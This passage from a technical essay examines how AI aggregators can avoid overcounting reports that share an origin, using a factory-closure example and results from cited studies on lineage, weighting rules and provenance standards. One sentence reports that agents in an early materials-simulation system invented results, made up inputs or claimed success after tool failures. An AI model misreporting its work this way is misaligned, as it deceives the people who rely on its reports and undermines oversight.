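| Trade magazine interview | A parts supplier: the factory has stopped ordering |
| AI agent's summary | Summary of the magazine interview |
| Local radio interview | The landlord: managers have given notice on the lease |

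The six reports have only three origins. If the rewrites and the summary are faithful copies, and the three origins err independently, the correct odds are 27 to 1, or 96.4%. Counting the reports separately would multiply the odds by 3 six times, giving 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

### Tracing claims back

The right-hand column of the table is hard to fill in. The website may cite only the newspaper, so the aggregator has to trace the story through the newspaper to the agency and then the official. *LINEAGE* (2026) tested search methods on research papers linked by chains of one to seven experimental comparisons, and the methods generally found fewer of the right papers as the chains grew longer. The benchmark covers papers, not individual claims, but tracing a claim has a similar problem because mistakes accumulate. An aggregator that gets each step right 90% of the time would get all of a five-step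 chain right only 59% of the time.

Tracing is easier inside a team of agents, because the system can log every search and page. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents an aggregator that can use such logs. It compares the agents' final answers, then searches the logs for keywords and reads only the steps it needs. This added 5.7% to the cost of running eight agents, whereas summarising every log added 41%. The tests measured answer quality, not whether the aggregator noticed shared origins, but the same tools could show that two agents had relied on one page.

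An aggregator has to trace a claim past the agent's report to the tool's output or the original document. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* reports that agents in an early version of DREAMS, a system that runs materials simulations, sometimes invented a final result, made up an input for a later step, or reported success when a tool had reported failure. An aggregator that stopped at the agent's report would have recorded an origin where none existed.

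### Grouping reports and marking gaps

Web addresses are a poor basis for grouping sources, since the six reports about the factory could easily have six different addresses. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a claim-checking system that compares evidence from PubMed (an index of medical papers), Google and Wikipedia. The language models were generally most confident when all three agreed. But a Wikipedia article may cite a paper that PubMed lists and Google finds, so the agreement could come from a single study.

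A report can belong to more than one group. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, a report inherits the origins of the reports it draws on and may add its own, and the aggregator counts the distinct origins. If the newspaper had also interviewed the factory's former manager, its article would belong to the agency's group and also add a fourth origin. An aggregator that deleted the article as a copy would lose that interview. Aggregators should group related reports without discarding what each one adds, as with several papers from one medical trial.

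The aggregator also has to use the source groups in its calculation. When Shao and colleagues only rearranged reports under source headings, the average accuracy of four models hardly changed.

Some lineages will remain unknown. If the radio station had quoted only "a person familiar with the plans", that person might have been the landlord or the supplier from the magazine. The aggregator should mark this lineage as unknown and allow for both possibilities. Treating it as a separate origin because nobody has found a link would repeat the original mistake.

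Bara describes several levels of information that an aggregator might have. At the lowest level, it has only the reports' text. A list of origins is better, and a full record of which report drew on which is better still. Even with a full record, the aggregator cannot determine how much weight the reports deserve without assumptions about how strongly their errors are related.

### Looking for a shared cause

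A factory that has stopped production to install new machines would also use less power and order fewer parts. If such a stoppage would make both the official's and the supplier's observations misleading, the two should count as one, even if the official and the supplier have never met and both are telling the truth. Combined with the landlord's statement, they then give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability of closure.

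To find such causes, the aggregator can take each pair of origins and ask what single fact would make both misleading. Both may have used the same method, sampled the same unrepresentative population, or had a motive to tell the same story. One model may also have misread all the documents in the same way. The answers suggest what to look up next. For the factory, a delivery record for new machines would be more useful than a seventh article about the power use. A prompt for an AI aggregator, like an analyst's checklist, should name independence explicitly.

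Sometimes the aggregator cannot find out whether a shared cause exists, but can estimate how likely one is. Suppose each observation is right 75% of the time, and the official's and supplier's observations are equally likely to always fail together or to fail independently. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 4.2, compared with 3 if they always fail together and 9 if independent. Adding the landlord's statement gives a probability of 92.6%.

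Searching for opposing evidence can also reveal a shared error. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on panels of language models that had all given the same answer to a medical question. The researchers retrieved evidence that might challenge the answer and asked the models to reconsider. This changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Asking the models to reconsider without new evidence changed nothing.

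If the search changes an answer, that is a better reason to withhold judgement than to accept the new answer. Suppose 80 of 100 unanimous answers are correct. At rates near the middle of those ranges, the search would change about four of the 20 wrong answers, but also three or four of the 80 correct ones. An unchanged answer gives limited reassurance, because the search also left most wrong answers unchanged.

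### Giving a range

Before the aggregator traces the six reports, they could justify anything from 75% confidence, if all are copies of one, to 99.9%, if all are independent. Tracing them to three origins lowers the maximum to 96.4%. If the aggregator can also establish that the landlord's information is independent of the other two origins, the minimum rises to 90%.

The result ranges from 90% to 96.4%, depending on whether the lower power use and the missing orders have a common cause. If the aggregator reports this reason with the range, readers can see which question is still open.

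The range also shows when further checking is worthwhile. An investor who will sell if closure is at least 90% likely can stop checking here, because both ends of the range lead to the same decision. If the range were 75% to 96.4%, the investor would have reason to investigate the landlord's statement before deciding.

This range reflects only uncertainty about dependence. If each origin favoured closure only 2 to 1, the same calculation would give 80% to 88.9%. The situation can also be worse than full dependence. Someone spreading a false story may plant it with every source, which would make unanimity more likely when the story is false than when it is true, so agreement would count against the claim.

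Standard methods for setting ranges may not solve the problem. Conformal methods use errors on past cases to set ranges with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that strong dependence between agents may violate the assumptions behind that guarantee.

### Removing one origin at a time

An aggregator can test how much its conclusion depends on each origin by repeating the calculation without it. Jain and Vedam (2026) do something similar for single documents in *CUE-R*, changing one retrieved item at a time to measure its effect on a model's answer. But if an aggregator counts all six factory reports separately, dropping any one of them lowers its confidence only from 99.9% to 99.6%. It has to remove all the reports from an origin together, as with the copied rows in the analysts' matrix.

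| Origin removed | If all three are independent | If power use and orders share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 90% |
| Official | 90% | 90% |
| Supplier | 90% | 90% |
| Landlord | 90% | 75% |
| Official and supplier | 75% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, removing the landlord's statement has the largest effect, although only one of the six reports contains it. Removing all three reports that repeat the official's observation has no effect in that column because the supplier's observation provides the same support. The last row shows why the aggregator should also test removing origins together when they may share a cause.

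### What it costs to count each source once

A count-once rule is much simpler than these checks, and it gives the right answer when every later report is a perfect copy. Otherwise it can discard useful evidence.

Shao and colleagues used the yes-or-no setting described earlier, where two sources each produce three reports and each report has a 65% chance of being right. They calculated each rule's loss as the average squared difference between its probability and the correct one. The table gives the square root of this loss, in percentage points, as a typical error.

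| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| Count each source's first report | 21.1 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority answer | 13.7 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Remove repeated sentences | 18.5 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |

At a dependence of 0, reports from the same source make independent mistakes, so counting only the first report from each source discards four of six useful reports. This performs worse than counting every report, both at 0 and at a dependence of 0.3. Removing repeated sentences also performs badly. Every report used the same sentence in half the cases, so the rule deleted reports that contained new evidence, and it deleted nothing in the other half because the wording varied.

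The majority rule beats the first-report rule whenever a source's reports can disagree. As explained earlier, two yeses and a no from one source are worth exactly one yes, so the majority rule correctly gives 65% from an even starting point. The first-report rule also gives 65% if a yes arrives first, but one time in three the no arrives first and it gives 35%. The first-report rule also lets anyone who controls the order of arrival, or the ranking of search results, choose which report counts.

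Both rules count an agreeing source as one report, which gives it too little weight unless its reports are perfect copies. The majority rule therefore reduces the loss but does not remove it.

### Why the same instruction helped some models and harmed others

Shao and colleagues also instructed language models to follow the first-report rule and compared their answers with and without the instruction. Its effect depended mainly on how each model weighed the reports without it.

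Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right before they were given the instruction. They followed it in every case, so they reproduced the rule's errors. At a dependence of 0, their typical error rose from less than one percentage point to 21 points.

Claude Haiku 5.5 normally gave agreeing reports too much weight. When the reports were perfect copies, the instruction cut the model's typical error from 17.7 points to 3.2. But when the reports were independent, it raised the error from 11.8 points to 20.8. The instruction started to help at a dependence somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

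GPT-6 Luna usually gave too little weight to the reports and often repeated the starting probability. At a dependence of 0, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28.1 points to 25.5, even though Luna rarely followed it. Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models followed the rule would have rated Opus and Sol as successes and Luna as a failure.

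The researchers also tried a gentler note, in which they told the model that copies add no information, that other reports from the same source may add some, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped much less than the count-once instruction in the cases where Haiku overcounted most.

To estimate how much the instruction helps a system, a developer can run the system with and without it on questions with known answers and compare the Brier scores. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison whenever the model or prompt changes. Their full set of tests cost between $0.43 and $80.06 per model across four models.

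### Two acceptance tests

Two tests check whether an aggregator responds to evidence instead of the number of reports. Adding a paraphrase of an existing report should not raise the aggregator's confidence, but adding an independent observation that agrees should.

In the factory case, suppose the aggregator starts out 90% confident of closure. A reworded version of the landlord's interview should not change that. If a reporter then learns from the factory's bank that managers are closing the factory's accounts, and this also favours closure 3 to 1, confidence should rise to 96.4%.

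An aggregator needs to pass both tests. One that ignores all agreement would pass the paraphrase test, because agreement would not raise its confidence, but it would fail the test with the bank's information. One that counts every report would fail the paraphrase test and pass the test with the bank's information.

Developers should include test reports that are copies with different wording and separate observations with similar wording. If every paraphrase is nearly identical to the original and every new observation reads differently, a program that only compares text could pass.

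Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports that had the same author and gave the same answer, but one repeated an existing observation and the other introduced a new measurement. They measured how differently a model treated the two reports against how differently it should have treated them. A score of 1 means the right difference on average, and 0 means no difference. After ordinary training on the task, two small models scored 0.03 and 0.07, so they barely distinguished copies from new evidence.

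A re-reading is a harder test because it should raise confidence, but by less than an independent report would. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Opus and Sol passed this test, but Haiku changed its answers by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount, and Luna showed no reliable response. An aggregator can pass the two basic tests and still change its answers too much after a re-reading.

### Designs that use lineage

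Some systems give less weight to reports with overlapping lineages. Bara describes a 2026 design by Wu in which the combined weight of all reports from one origin equals their effective number. This weighting is exact under the assumptions described earlier, but the designer has to supply the correlation between the reports' errors.

*Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes a similar discount for agents that have retrieved some of the same documents. Shao and colleagues adapted its formula to their yes-or-no setting, giving each report a weight of 1 / (1 + 2o), where o is its total overlap with the other reports. A report with no overlap has a weight of 1. Two reports from the same source each have a weight of one third, and three each have one fifth.

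Under the formula, three perfect copies count as only 0.6 of a report, so adding copies lowers confidence. The formula passes the paraphrase test as stated because confidence does not rise, but confidence should not change at all. The formula's typical error was 20.4 percentage points at a dependence of 0 and 6.6 at full dependence, and the majority rule did better at all four dependence levels. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 1 would make three copies count as exactly one report. These figures show that the strength of such a discount needs tuning, but they do not show how the original system performs on its intended tasks.

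Training a model to use lineage has produced larger improvements, though only in artificial settings. Huang and colleagues wrote groups of related scenarios and specified in each prompt which reports drew on which. During training, they penalised a model if its answer changed when a report merely repeated existing evidence, or if new evidence changed its answer by the wrong amount.

The new training reduced errors in the response to new evidence by 41% and 44% in the two models, compared with ordinary training. Scores for telling copies from new measurements rose from nearly zero to 0.78 and 0.77. After eight repetitions of a claim, the ordinarily trained models' answers had shifted by the equivalent of about 75% to 89%, compared with 75% to about 77% with the new training.

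The models had therefore not simply learned to ignore everything new. But both models were small (about four billion parameters), the questions were all yes-or-no, and every lineage record was correct. The new training also used 13 versions of each scenario, compared with seven in the ordinary training, which may explain part of the improvement. The models' probabilities became slightly less accurate when the scenarios used unfamiliar starting probabilities and track records. How well the method works with incomplete or false records is unknown.

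### When agreement passes for reliability

Other designs give more weight to reliable sources but estimate reliability from agreement among sources. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) start by giving every source an equal vote on a set of questions. They score each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, use those scores as new voting weights, and repeat the process until the weights settle.

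This works well when good sources outnumber bad ones or bad sources make different mistakes. In one test with claims from real people, the method estimated reliabilities of 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with fact-checked values of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. It also beat plain majority voting in simulations with sources of varying reliability.

Copying can defeat this method, however. Suppose five websites answer every question. Three of them publish the same answers, which are right 60% of the time. The other two do their own research and are each right 90% of the time. The three copies win every vote, so the method rates them as perfectly reliable. It rates the two better sites at about 54%, because that is how often they agree with the copies. In the next round the copies have even more influence. The final answers are right 60% of the time, although either of the better sites alone would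 have been right 90% of the time. Hwang and colleagues varied the reliability of the sources in their experiments, but not how much the sources copied, and they don't mention copying in their list of limitations.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) measures agreement more carefully. It rewards two sources for taking the same position on the same claim, then subtracts how often their positions match on unrelated claims. Sources that contradict every claim also match on unrelated claims, so they gain nothing from agreeing with each other. In the paper's test, four such sources misled a majority-based score but not this one.

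Copies still score well under this method because their answers match on the same claim but not especially often across unrelated claims. Accurate, independent sources produce the same pattern. The method's theoretical guarantees assume that sources are conditionally independent.

The main experiments did not test that assumption. For each question, the researchers created four reliable sources by paraphrasing one reference answer, then added a brief correct source and two unreliable ones. The method reached 72.3% accuracy on one set of questions and 77.1% on another, compared with at most 38.6% for simpler methods. This shows it can filter out false and manipulative text. But the "corroboration" it rewarded was agreement among four versions of one text that happened to be correct, so four paraphrases of a false article could earn the same reward.

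Reliability weighting is therefore safer after an aggregator has grouped reports by origin. In the example of the five websites, the three copies would then share one vote, and the two better sites would outvote them whenever the two agreed.

### What provenance standards can record

Most of these checks would be easier if documents came with a record of their history. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives software a common format for recording what a document was derived from, what process produced it and who was responsible. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media organisations, attaches a signed history to an image, video or other file. This history can include the file's creator, later edits and source material.

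An aggregator could use such records to fill in much of the factory table automatically. The newspaper's article would point to the agency's story, and the agent's summary would point to the magazine interview. If the official later withdrew the statement about power use, the aggregator could find every report that relied on it.

An aggregator would still have to estimate how much its sources depend on one another. Huang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both supplied the correct lineage in their experiments' prompts, so their results do not show how well a model would use the incomplete records attached to ordinary documents.

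Records can also be missing or false. Many pages have none, and a publisher can strip them out when copying a file. A valid digital signature shows that nobody has changed a record since someone signed it, but the signer may have lied. Bara points out that anyone who benefits from appearing independent has a reason to hide where a claim came from. If the trade magazine had invented its supplier and taken the story from the news agency, a false record would make the aggregator count three origins instead of two and raise the calculated probability from 90% to 96.4%.

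Honest publishers may also have good reasons to withhold information. A newspaper may need to protect a source but still want to show that this person is not the one who spoke to the radio station. Bara suggests it may be possible to prove that two reports have different origins without revealing either origin, but leaves the method as an open problem.

Even complete and accurate records would not reveal every shared error. They would correctly list the official and the supplier as separate origins, but neither document's history would mention the new machines, so an aggregator that relied on the records alone would answer 96.4%.
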